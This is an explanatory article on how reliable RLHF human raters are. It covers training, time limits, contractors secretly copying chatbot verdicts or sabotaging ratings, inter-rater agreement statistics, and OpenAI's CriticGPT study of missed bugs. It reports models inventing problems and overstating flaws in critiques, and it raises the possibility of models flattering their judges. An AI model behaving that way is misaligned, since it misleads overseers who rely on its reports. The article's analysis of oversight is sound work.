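The survey measured opinions, and how rushed raters feel may not reflect how well they judge. Vendors are better placed to find out whether time pressure affects accuracy, because they can compare how long raters take with how well they do on test items. The interviews show that workers at several vendors face time limits too short for a proper check on some tasks.

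### Training and checking the raters

Some raters get more preparation than this. A writer for The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, joined an "advanced generalists program", where she read long documents on how to rate responses for accuracy, instruction following, writing style and safety, and took an online assessment. The onboarding took seven or eight hours and paid $350. In the union's survey, by contrast, 26% of respondents said they received no pay for training time, 36% called their training "not effective" and 15% called it "highly effective".

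General training of this kind can teach raters what the categories mean but can't prepare them for every answer they will see. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that there was almost no training, and that workers had to reach 97% accuracy using instructions that did not cover the range of responses they rated each day.

The value of a 97% accuracy target depends on who decided what counts as accurate. One worker at Telus said the employer scores raters every week on quality-control tasks. Employers usually do this by including items they already have an answer for. Suppose one of those items is the /safedir function, and the person who set the answer did not think of symbolic links. A rater who prefers the insecure version would pass, while one who spots the hole and marks the function down would lose points and learn not to mark it down again.

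Appeals could correct this if managers had time for them. The former Outlier worker who complained of losing marks to a non-expert said managers often told people to raise their average by submitting more good work instead of appealing. For a vendor, this is cheap and probably harmless when reviewers make random mistakes. But it fails when the reviewer regularly knows less than the rater, because the rater then loses marks for the expert judgements she was hired to make.

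Raters also have few ways to ask what a task requires. Alba reports that those on Bard could contact Google only through a comments box on each task. Victoria told Bianet that team leads seldom answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines, and that some had written "No DMs!" on their profiles. Only 14% of the union's respondents said their employer's standards for staying in good standing were completely clear.

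Speed is easier to measure than accuracy. Ed Stackhouse, who rated for Google through the contractor Appen, said that an automated system flagged workers for taking too long. Google disputed this and said that Appen handled all performance reviews. Josh Dzieza writes in The Verge, as quoted by Longreads, that specialists can earn decent money if they "move fast" and satisfy each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". The rater in the Guardian's account who edited text about bladder cancer was also under pressure to work faster, Tangermann notes.

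### Raters who use AI

A rater short of time can ask a chatbot which answer is better and copy its verdict. Cox reported in September 2026 that contractors on OpenAI's projects had lost their jobs for using AI in their work. All three OpenAI contractors he interviewed said the rules forbid reviewers from using AI. One said they saw people do it "all the time" and that in a group of thousands, "there are tons that have been caught".

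Another contractor admitted to using AI while helping to train OpenAI's models, and shared what they said was a termination letter referring to problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor told Cox they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. They did not blame a time limit, and Cox's report does not establish that short deadlines cause people to use AI.

Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox spoke to, replied that it hires experts for their judgement and that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. The dismissals show that Mercor enforces the rule in some cases, but not how many people break it, because a vendor can only dismiss the ones it catches.

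Raters who use chatbots to do their work are hard to catch. Under the rules in an internal document, contractors who review other people's work may not use AI detectors such as GPTZero, because the detectors are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work, and they must judge the overall pattern. They may not tell the rater what made them suspicious, since that would help cheats avoid detection, but this also makes it hard for an innocent rater to defend herself. Looking for AI-style prose doesn't help when a rater writes nothing and only clicks on the answer that a chatbot prefers.

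Scale AI seems to have had a worse version of this problem earlier. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an Inc. magazine investigation of "Bulba Experts", a Scale program that was supposed to supply Google with specialists between March 2023 and April 2024. Internal documents described contributors who wrote gibberish, submitted false information or used GPT to generate their "thought processes". A former manager said that nobody verified degrees and that the company once sent 800 spammers to a single team.

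Supervisors at Scale were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a type of tool that the document for OpenAI's reviewers now prohibits. Former contractors said many spammers still got paid. Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before any work reached a customer. The documents are therefore good evidence of what contributors submitted, but they don't show how much of it Google used for training.

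### When copying a model makes the rating better

A rater who copies a model's answer may give a more accurate rating than she would have alone. If she knows nothing about petri dishes and the chatbot is usually right about them, her employer could even get better data because she cheated. But the developer could have asked the chatbot directly for much less money. It pays people partly to find out where the model is wrong, which it can't learn from an answer copied from a model.

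Suppose a chatbot picks the better answer in 85 of 100 difficult comparisons and a rater working alone picks it in 70. If she copies the chatbot, her score rises to 85, but the two never disagree, so all 15 of the chatbot's mistakes remain in the ratings. If she works alone and her mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, the two will disagree on about 36 comparisons, including 10 or 11 of those 15 mistakes. A developer could send the disagreements to a specialist and correct most of what the chatbot got wrong.

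In practice, the same questions are often hard for both people and models, so an honest rater would expose fewer than 10 of the mistakes, though she is still more useful than the copy. Consulting a chatbot is most dangerous when it is closely related to the model in training, because the two are likely to miss the same mistakes. For example, ChatGPT wrote the insecure /safedir function, and a rater who asks ChatGPT to assess it may get the answer that the path check looks fine.

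Some AI assistance can help raters. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, model-written criticisms helped labelers find more planted flaws, and the labelers could reject a criticism. The researchers also knew who had received help and could measure its effect. When raters secretly copy from a model, the developer records the model's opinion as a human one and has no way to adjust for it.

### Careless and hostile ratings

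Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked on training models for various AI companies. This person sometimes paid "zero attention" and chose answers at random, and at other times deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. They doubted it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating.

They are probably right about the random choices, because scattered mistakes favour no particular behaviour and Christiano and colleagues' reward model already allowed for them. Deliberate sabotage is worse because it consistently pushes towards bad answers, but it takes some skill. A saboteur who can't see the security hole in the /safedir function may pick the secure version by mistake, thinking it is the worse one.

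We can't tell from one anonymous person's account how common sabotage is, and a vendor that scores raters on items with known answers should notice a rater who keeps choosing the worst response. But a rater who copies a good chatbot would pass the same test, quite possibly with a higher score than an honest colleague.

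## What does agreement between raters say about their competence?

Test items with known answers can catch a careless rater, but somebody has to write those answers, and most real prompts come without one. Developers therefore also check whether raters agree with each other. This takes less work because it needs no answer key, but two raters who make the same mistake score as well as two who are right.

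### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all two-way comparisons, so a raw figure of 72% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the raw agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if two people chose at random but used each option as often as the real raters did. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to more than two raters. On scales with several points, weighted versions count a large disagreement more heavily than a small one.

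The table works through two invented cases, each with two raters and 100 items.

| | Which answer is better, A or B? | Is this answer safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A / both say "safe" | 36 | 90 |
| Both choose B / both say "unsafe" | 36 | 2 |
| They disagree | 28 (14 each way) | 8 (4 each way) |
| Raw agreement | 72% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.44 | 0.91 |

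In the safety case, each rater calls 94 answers safe, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.94² + 0.06², or about 89%, of all answers. Kappa is low because this leaves little room for agreement above chance. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, calls this the "Kappa Paradox" and uses Gwet's AC1 instead. With two categories, AC1 takes chance agreement to be 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "safe" ratings. Here, that makes chance agreement 11% and AC1 0.91.

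The more useful score depends on what the developer wants to know. If the developer cares mainly about unsafe answers, 0.29 is the better guide, because both raters flagged only two of the ten answers that at least one of them flagged. A rater who clicked "safe" every time without reading would still agree with either of them on 94% of answers.

### What developers have reported

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) has the best-documented early figures on rater agreement. In that OpenAI project, paid labelers chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. OpenAI published agreement rates for InstructGPT's labelers in 2022, and Anthropic compared its crowdworkers with its researchers. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports Gwet's AC2, a weighted version of AC1, for the people who evaluated its chat models before release.

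| Source | Who judged the same items | Agreement | Kind of rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | A labeler and a researcher | 77% | Research project |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 73% | Not paid raters |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labelers | 72% | Research project |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labelers who supplied training data | 72.6% | Production |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labelers who supplied none | 77.3% | Hired to check the results |
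| Bai and colleagues | A crowdworker and a researcher | About 63% | Before Anthropic's first release |
| *Llama 2* | Three raters, on helpfulness | AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 | Production (evaluation) |
| *Llama 2* | Three raters, on safety | AC2 of 0.70 to 0.95 | Production (evaluation) |

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) reports that its researchers agreed with Scale AI's labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. These figures almost certainly come from choices among four answers, where guessing gives 25%, because 38% would be worse than chance for a choice between two. They are therefore not directly comparable with the other agreement rates.

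OpenAI's InstructGPT result slightly weakens the case for treating agreement between raters as a measure of quality. The labelers who supplied training data had passed a screening test, and Coyne notes that OpenAI used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers when choosing them. A second group of labelers took no such test, yet its members agreed with each other more often. The two groups may have rated different outputs, so this doesn't show that screening lowered agreement.

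Bai and colleagues described their 63% agreement rate as poor. They had chosen crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges, and had not filtered them by agreement. The rate comes from about 320 comparisons. They suspected these were unusually hard, because their reward model also predicted the crowdworkers' choices several points less well on them than on the full test set.

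Agreement also depends heavily on which answers the raters see. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the least proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, while the most proficient agreed with them about 85% of the time on the easiest. Meta's agreement scores for helpfulness were at the low end of their range when Llama 2 was compared with ChatGPT, because the two were closely matched, and at the high end when one model was clearly better. Its agreement scores for safety were highest for models that rarely broke the rules, much as in the right-hand column of the worked example.

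A developer should therefore expect agreement to fall as its models improve, even if its raters stay the same. Anthropic saw a similar decline in how accurately its reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices, from 74% on answers from its early models to 70% on answers from a better system and 67% on answers from models it had trained with RLHF. Two answers may seem close because both are good, or because the raters can no longer see the difference.

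Developers have since disclosed less about their preference data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) complained in *HelpSteer2* that most models, including GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, came without detailed information about this data. Meta had reported more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, but for Llama 3 it gave only a total of ten million samples, which also included example answers. OpenAI did report agreement between raters in its 2024 code-review study, and it was low for critiques of unmodified code. The table's figures for ordinary comparisons from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are three to six years old.

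### Filters and clearer instructions

NVIDIA has published more, because it releases rating data for others to train reward models on. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 US contractors working through Scale AI scored answers on several qualities. Weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first. NVIDIA then clarified its guidelines, collected up to five ratings for each answer and kept the three that agreed most, while Scale AI removed ratings from people who often disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706. It reached 0.791 after NVIDIA dropped the answers on which raters still disagreed widely, by which point about half of all the ratings had been removed.

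*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) extended the method to specialists. More than 6,400 people took part. Raters of science answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Weighted kappa was 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general questions.

These are the highest figures for any large group of raters discussed here, but they describe the data after filtering. If five people choose between two answers by tossing a coin, at least three of them will always match, so keeping the three ratings that agree most gives perfect agreement among people who never read the answers. The effect is weaker for NVIDIA's raters because they used a six-point scale, but the filter still raises kappa regardless of what the raters know. The filter may be why specialists and generalists score almost the same.

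NVIDIA wanted clean training data, and this kind of filter removes a lot of careless work. It can also discard an expert's rating if she is the only one of five raters to notice a security flaw.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports agreement among 16 experts hired for a research dataset. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, very close to the first column of the worked example. Kappa was higher on law (0.503) than on the arts (0.348). These experts agreed about as often as OpenAI's labelers did in 2020, though the experts' material was much harder.

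Smaller groups of raters outside production have reached kappas or alphas of around 0.7. *RAVEL* (2026) found 0.71 among 36 hired writing experts who scored model-written texts. *Omni-Reward* (2025) found 0.701 among a few PhD students and discarded the 15% of samples on which they could not agree. The tasks and scales differ too much for these figures to show which group judged best.

Better instructions can raise agreement without raters learning more about the subject. *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking a draft guideline for gaps before experts see it, so that they don't each fill the gaps in their own way. Coyne suspects that vague instructions explain some of the low agreement in published RLHF work. But a precise instruction can also lead raters to agree on the wrong answer. If a guideline told raters to ignore security unless the user asked about it, they would agree more often about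 the /safedir function and choose the insecure version.

Agreement is more useful for spotting raters who aren't trying. In *PriorProof* (2026), four experts received $1,500 each to judge how new the techniques in formal mathematical proofs were. One, whose median response time was about seven seconds, still matched the majority on 28 of 36 votes (78%), compared with 33 to 35 for the other three. That expert was fully consistent in only 4 of 12 groups of related judgements, compared with 9 to 11 for the others. The researchers excluded the fast rater, but only after computing their results with all four.

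Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not improve their reward model. A low agreement score may identify the occasional rater who isn't reading, but agreement seems to be a poor way to rank the others.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that one answer in every comparison really is better, that each rater picks it with probability *p*, and that the raters' mistakes are unrelated. Two raters agree when both are right, which has probability *p*², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)². Their rate of agreement is therefore

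$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

and solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which implies that each picked the better answer about 84% of the time. The same calculation gives 87% for the labelers who supplied no training data. Accuracy is higher than agreement because two raters usually disagree when either one makes a mistake.

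The equation also has a solution in which InstructGPT's labelers pick the better answer 16% of the time, because two raters who are each wrong 84% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 84% of the time. Nobody thinks OpenAI's labelers were that bad, but we know this from other evidence, not from the agreement rate.

Anthropic's 63% would imply an accuracy of about 76% if researchers and crowdworkers were equally good. They may not have been. If one person is right with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, they agree with probability

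$$a = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If the researchers were 90% accurate, the crowdworkers were right about 66% of the time. If the researchers were 80% accurate, the estimate for the crowdworkers rises to 72%.

Applied to Stiennon and colleagues' figures, the same formula makes the labelers more accurate than the researchers. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which makes them 84% accurate. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, which makes the labelers 90% accurate. This is odd because OpenAI had defined a good summary as one that its researchers judged to be good, and had trained the labelers to match them. The four-point gap between the agreement rates is within the margin of error, so it may be noise.

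### How the estimate goes wrong

The calculation assumes that every comparison has a right answer and that the raters' mistakes are unrelated. Both assumptions often fail, and their failures bias the estimate in opposite directions. In every row of the table below, two raters agree on 73 of 100 comparisons. The numbers of traps and matters of taste are invented.

| What the 100 comparisons contain | Accuracy where one answer is better |
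|---|---|
| 100 with a better answer, and unrelated mistakes | 84% |
| 100 with a better answer, including 20 traps that fool every rater | 63% |
| 60 with a better answer, and 40 that are purely a matter of taste | 94% |

In the row with traps, raters agree on all 20 traps and are wrong each time. To reach 73 agreements, they need to agree on only 53 of the other 80, which requires 79% accuracy on those and gives 63% accuracy overall. In the row with matters of taste, they agree on half of the 40 by chance, so they must agree on 53 of the remaining 60, which requires 94% accuracy on those.

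Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. The crowdworkers could have found the problem in seconds by opening the links, but Anthropic had not expected them to do much fact-checking. Two crowdworkers who both skip the check will tend to agree that the answer with a link is better.

People are also inconsistent in their own judgments on matters of taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who were not production raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They were choosing which answer they would rather receive from an assistant that remembers its users, and they preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much" better and 59% where they had called it "slightly" better. The scale also allowed "about the same", so some of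 the changes may not have been full reversals. People do not become less competent in three days, so if they agree with themselves this rarely on some questions, 72% agreement between two strangers need not mean that either is a poor judge.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that both human raters and a model judge agreed most on an image-generation task with a target to match, and less on two open-ended tasks. We would expect this if taste causes much of the disagreement. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons with each other, compared with 65% to 80% without discussion. Some had presumably overlooked something that a colleague pointed out, though colleagues can also talk each other into a shared mistake.

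Agreement is a sensible check on only some kinds of rating. Coyne argues that it suits raters who stand in for the designers or give evidence about facts, because they have a standard to converge on. It does not suit raters who represent the public, since a fair sample of a divided public should disagree.

### How many raters an item needs

A developer also has to decide how many people should judge each item. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, Meta used three raters, and NVIDIA used three to five. A study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology tested whether numbers like these give reproducible results. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the researchers built a simulator from five real datasets on toxic comments, chatbot safety and offensiveness. They used it to create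 ratings for two models, one slightly worse than the other, and checked how reliably they could detect the gap as they varied the number of raters and items.

One to five raters per item were often too few, and capturing the full range of opinion generally took more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if they were divided well between items and raters. Many items with a few raters each worked better for measuring how often a model matched the majority verdict, while fewer items with many more raters each worked better for measuring how opinion divided on each item.

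Three raters can't reliably settle a contested item. If 60% of all possible raters prefer Answer A, two separate panels of three would reach the same majority verdict only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. With 11 raters on each panel, they would still agree only 63% of the time.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when each document got one rating than when half as many documents got two. This seems to point the other way, but the two results are compatible because a ranking averages over many items and so can be stable even when the individual ratings are unreliable. Training on comparisons also averages over many items, so collecting a single label per comparison is less risky than it sounds.

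Reproducible results may require more raters per item than the Google study suggests. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for raters' habits across items, such as consistent harshness. In one comparison, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100, and in another, on a dataset of toxic comments, it rose from 9 to 20. But reproducible results can still be wrong if the raters share a blind spot.

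### Comparing people with models

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) warns that a common way of testing whether a model judges better than people is misleading. The method compares how often the model matches the majority of human raters with how often two humans match each other. The formulas above show the problem. If the model and the human raters are each 84% accurate, with unrelated mistakes, two raters agree 73% of the time. The model matches the majority of three raters 79% of the time, because the majority makes fewer mistakes than one person. The model therefore appears six points better than the humans, even though it is equally accurate.

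In the dataset of research reports, the experts' 71.4% agreement is treated as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their choices. But if the experts disagreed only because they made independent mistakes, each would be about 83% accurate, and a model that always picked the better report would match a single expert 83% of the time. A model could therefore score above 71.4%, and such a score would not prove that it had learned to flatter its judges.

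A fairer test measures how well the model and the people each agree with the same individuals. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) did this with three experts who rated supportive conversations. On how well a reply expressed emotion, the experts' median reliability with each other was 0.53, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reliability with the experts was 0.71 when it was given examples. On a broader rating of empathy, the experts' reliability was again 0.53, but the model's was 0.29. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and the experts were not production raters.

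Even the fairer test favors a model that shares the raters' mistakes. The raters in the earlier example fall for 20 traps in every 100 comparisons, are 63% accurate and agree with each other 73% of the time. A model that falls for the same traps and is 90% accurate on everything else would be right 72% of the time overall and agree with a typical rater 78% of the time. An otherwise identical model that avoids every trap would be right 92% of the time but agree with a typical rater only 58% of the time, so it would look worse than both the other model and the humans.

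Models can also agree with each other because they make the same mistakes. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used four language models to judge whether legal answers were faithful to their sources, and pairs of them agreed 84.3% of the time. That is higher than any raw agreement rate in the table of developers' own raters, but the task was different, and models that learned from similar text may miss the same errors. Two copies of a program that always picks the longer answer would agree every time. Agreement alone can't show whether raters or models are more competent, because that requires knowing which answers are wrong.

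## How many bugs do ChatGPT's own contractors miss?

OpenAI gave the same buggy programs to ChatGPT's contractors and to two models, and both models found many more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues published the results in June 2024 but showed the contractors' catch rate only as a bar with no number, so the exact miss rate is not public. Their test is still the most direct public comparison of production raters with the models they rate, because the contractors and nearly all of the code came from the pipeline that trained ChatGPT.

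One of the models was the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, prompted to criticise code. The other was CriticGPT, a closely related model that OpenAI trained with RLHF to write critiques. A critique in this test consists of quotes from the code, each with a comment on what is wrong with it.

### The contractors and the two kinds of bug

The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. They declined only 4% of tasks, mostly because the task was broken or not in English, so they very rarely declined a program because it was too difficult. They took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique, more than three times as long as Google's raters had under GlobalLogic's shortened timer.

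The programs were short. OpenAI selected ChatGPT answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. The average answer in the training data was 300 to 400 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), or perhaps a few dozen lines.

OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code ChatGPT had written, so that it could tell when a reviewer missed one. In the paper's example, a user wanted a Python function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT wrote `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which creates n separate empty lists. A contractor changed this to `[[]] * n`, which looks like a neater way to do the same thing but creates a single list and refers to it n times. If a user asks for three lists and adds the number 7 to the first, the 7 appears in all three. Printing the lists before changing them won't reveal the bug, because both versions show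 three empty lists.

The contractor then described the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review, and ran a critic model on the damaged program. If the critic caught the bug in all three attempts, the contractor had to think of a trickier one. In the example, the critic flags the function's name as not very descriptive but misses the shared list, so the contractor can submit the bug.

Other bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes. A rater had caught each of them during ordinary work, given the answer a low score and explained the problem clearly.

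| | Inserted bugs | Previously detected bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the mistake | A contractor, deliberately | ChatGPT |
| How the bug got into the test | A critic model usually had to miss it at least once in three tries | A rater had already caught it |
| How hard it was for people to find | Harder | Easier |
| How serious it was | More serious on average | Less serious on average |

Both selection rules should have favored the contractors over the models. A critic that catches a bug nine times out of ten will catch it on all three tries 73% of the time, and the contractor is then supposed to replace the bug, so the rule removes many of the bugs that are easy for models to catch. At least one human rater had already noticed each detected bug.

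The same pool of contractors judged the critiques. They compared four at a time without knowing who or what had written them, and were given a description of the known bug. On seven-point scales, they rated whether each critique mentioned that bug, whether it missed anything else severe, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. Nobody rated their own critique in the evaluation. During training, contractors did rate bug descriptions they had written themselves, and they typically scored them higher than independent raters did.

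OpenAI also required the judges to explain their ratings in writing, had a more experienced reviewer check random tasks (a median of 14% per contractor), and gave them a Slack channel for questions. The judges had better support than most of the raters in the union's survey.

### What the models caught and what they invented

ChatGPT's success matters more here than CriticGPT's because OpenAI had trained CriticGPT mainly on inserted bugs. ChatGPT had no such training and still caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did.

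On these programs, the judges preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The margin was smaller for previously detected bugs.

| Comparison on previously detected bugs | How often judges preferred the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% |
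| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6% to 65.8% |

A 69% interval is about half as wide as the usual 95% interval. At 95%, the interval for CriticGPT against contractors would run from roughly 58% to 67%, still well above an even split. OpenAI's announcement also gives 63% for CriticGPT against ChatGPT, which is a separate result that rounds to the same number.

The 62.8% is not a share of bugs caught. A judge may prefer a critique because it is clearer or better organised, and McAleese and colleagues warn that preferences of this kind can flatter models. Their data on agreement also suggest that the catch rates are more reliable than the preferences. Judges agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive, nitpicked or invented a problem. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for low-rated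 ChatGPT code that came without a bug description. (The paper shows these rates only as bars too.)

The contractors invented far fewer problems than the models and made fewer petty complaints. ChatGPT did worst, followed by CriticGPT.

For example, CriticGPT objected to the path check in the /safedir function and named both holes, the similarly named folder and the symbolic link. Its first suggested fix, comparing whole folder names instead of characters, would close only the first hole. CriticGPT also complained that the function opened files only for reading and that its error messages might reveal too much, but McAleese and colleagues say it overstated how serious these issues were. A rater who trusted the whole list would be right about the security holes but might mark the answer down too much.

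McAleese and colleagues found that their models faced a trade-off between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the known bug, and models that invented more problems also caught more real ones. CriticGPT's main version produced 28 candidate critiques for each program and picked one using a reward model's score plus a bonus for each problem listed. With a larger bonus, it caught more bugs and raised more false alarms. At its usual setting, it listed about four problems. Without this search, it made fewer false claims but could be less thorough than plain ChatGPT on the previously detected bugs.

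The contractors' catch rate may therefore be low partly because they were reluctant to write down anything they weren't sure of. A fairer comparison would have each contractor make as many claims as the model and count the real bugs among them. OpenAI did not publish such a comparison. It also did not know which balance of missed bugs and false alarms would produce the best training data.

### People working with a critic

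In another part of the test, contractors started with a critique written by CriticGPT and could edit it. They often kept or deleted the model's comments but added their own less often, so they were more useful for filtering its comments than for finding more problems. Their final critiques were much more thorough than those of contractors working alone, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's but more than those of unaided contractors.

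Whether the people improved on the model depends on the measure. McAleese and colleagues report that the teams achieved a better trade-off between thoroughness and false claims than any setting of the model alone. But Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, write that CriticGPT failed to raise the human-AI team above the AI's own performance. This is true of bug-finding, where the people contributed mainly by rejecting bad complaints. That is still useful if those complaints would otherwise be used for training.

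Help from a model can also lead people to misjudge things they would have got right on their own. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on the research platform Prolific, on tasks such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans. On questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, committees of three were right 36.7% of the time unaided, but only 20.6% of the time when their members saw three candidate answers from Sonnet. The tasks did not include code review, and the participants were not production raters. Still, the result suggests that even a thorough critique could impair a rater's own judgement.

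### Why the contractors missed so much

McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques to find out what had gone wrong. Their main explanation is that the contractors wrote shorter reviews, with fewer comments, even though they took 50 minutes. The second is that contractors lacked some knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and the third is that some bugs were hard to spot. The researchers believe these explanations account for most of the gap, but they did not measure how much each one contributed.

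The order matters because a contractor who reports few bugs may know enough to find more. For example, they may know that `[[]] * n` repeats a single list, but stop reading closely after finding two other faults. A developer could try to fix this by paying for each verified bug or giving reviewers a checklist. Neither would help a contractor who has never used the program's library. That contractor needs time to learn it, or should pass the task to a colleague who knows it.

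The two causes are hard to separate because missing knowledge also produces short reviews: people who see nothing wrong have nothing to write. McAleese and colleagues could see that contractors sometimes lacked the relevant knowledge, but if a critique doesn't mention a line, readers can't tell whether the contractor checked and approved it or never considered it.

These contractors were not the best available. McAleese and colleagues thought it "surely possible" to find people who could beat the models of the time. They called the contractors representative of the experienced people OpenAI used in production, which makes them more informative about what production raters miss than exceptional reviewers would be.

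### Errors in answers that raters called flawless

The bug test had contractors write critiques, which is not their usual job. McAleese and colleagues also checked ratings that contractors had already made for ChatGPT. They ran CriticGPT, without its search step, on a large share of the training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that there was a problem and said it substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers down to a similar degree only 6% of the time.

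The 24% covers only the answers that raters called flawless and in which CriticGPT reported a problem. The paper does not say how many there were, so the figure can't be used as the share of all "flawless" answers in which raters overlooked a serious problem. If CriticGPT reported problems in 400 of every 1,000 answers that raters called flawless, reviewers would have confirmed problems in 96 of the 1,000, or 9.6%. If it reported problems in 800, they would have confirmed problems in 192, or 19.2%.

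Even with that number, the true rate would still be uncertain. CriticGPT surely missed some errors, which would make the true rate higher, but reviewers may also have accepted some false complaints, which would make it lower. CriticGPT had been trained to criticise code, so this task was outside its training.

The gap between 24% and 6% also doesn't show exactly how much the critiques helped, because McAleese and colleagues do not say whether the second raters worked only on answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If they worked on a mix of all the answers rated flawless, their set probably contained fewer errors to begin with. Some of the difference would then come from CriticGPT picking out weaker answers, and some from reviewers being told where to look.

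According to McAleese and colleagues, the audit found hundreds of problems in ChatGPT answers that contractors had given top ratings. Two raters seldom disagreed this much about an answer rated flawless, but they may have missed the same errors.

OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that had passed human review. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them. That is 59.4% of the suspicious tasks, but it only establishes that at least 16% of the whole set was flawed, since the other 362 tasks could all be sound. The original reviewers were judging test problems rather than a model's answers, so the audit doesn't directly measure how well RLHF raters perform.

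### Choosing the program that works

A smaller experiment in the paper, using programming contest problems, comes closest to an ordinary RLHF comparison. Contractors from the same pool saw two solutions to a problem, one that passed the contest's tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the one that worked and could not run the code. Guessing would be right half the time.

The contractors' accuracy fell sharply as problems became harder. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic seemed to help a little, but the effect was not statistically significant. McAleese and colleagues show the result in a chart, without exact percentages.

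ChatGPT rarely solved the hard problems, so to build the pairs, OpenAI sampled many attempts until one passed. The critic had only one attempt at each critique and no search. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this imbalance partly explains why the critiques were of so little use, since the critic could not spot bugs in solutions that had taken much more computation to find.

This experiment avoids two weaknesses of the main test. The contest's tests, rather than anyone's taste, determine which program is right, and the contractors choose a program instead of writing a list. But the conditions were much harsher, because raters could not run the programs to check a suspected bug, as the critique writers could. Contest problems also differ from most of the coding requests ChatGPT receives. The experiment shows that production raters can fail to tell working code from broken code when the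 problem is hard enough and they cannot run it, but not how often this happens in their daily work.

### Short programs and unnatural bugs

Every bug had a known location in a short piece of code, so a reviewer could point to it. Mistakes in real software may be spread over several files, and McAleese and colleagues did not test any of that kind. Longer programs would have given people more to read in their 50 minutes, but they might also have been harder for the models of 2024, so it isn't clear whether the gap between people and models would have grown.

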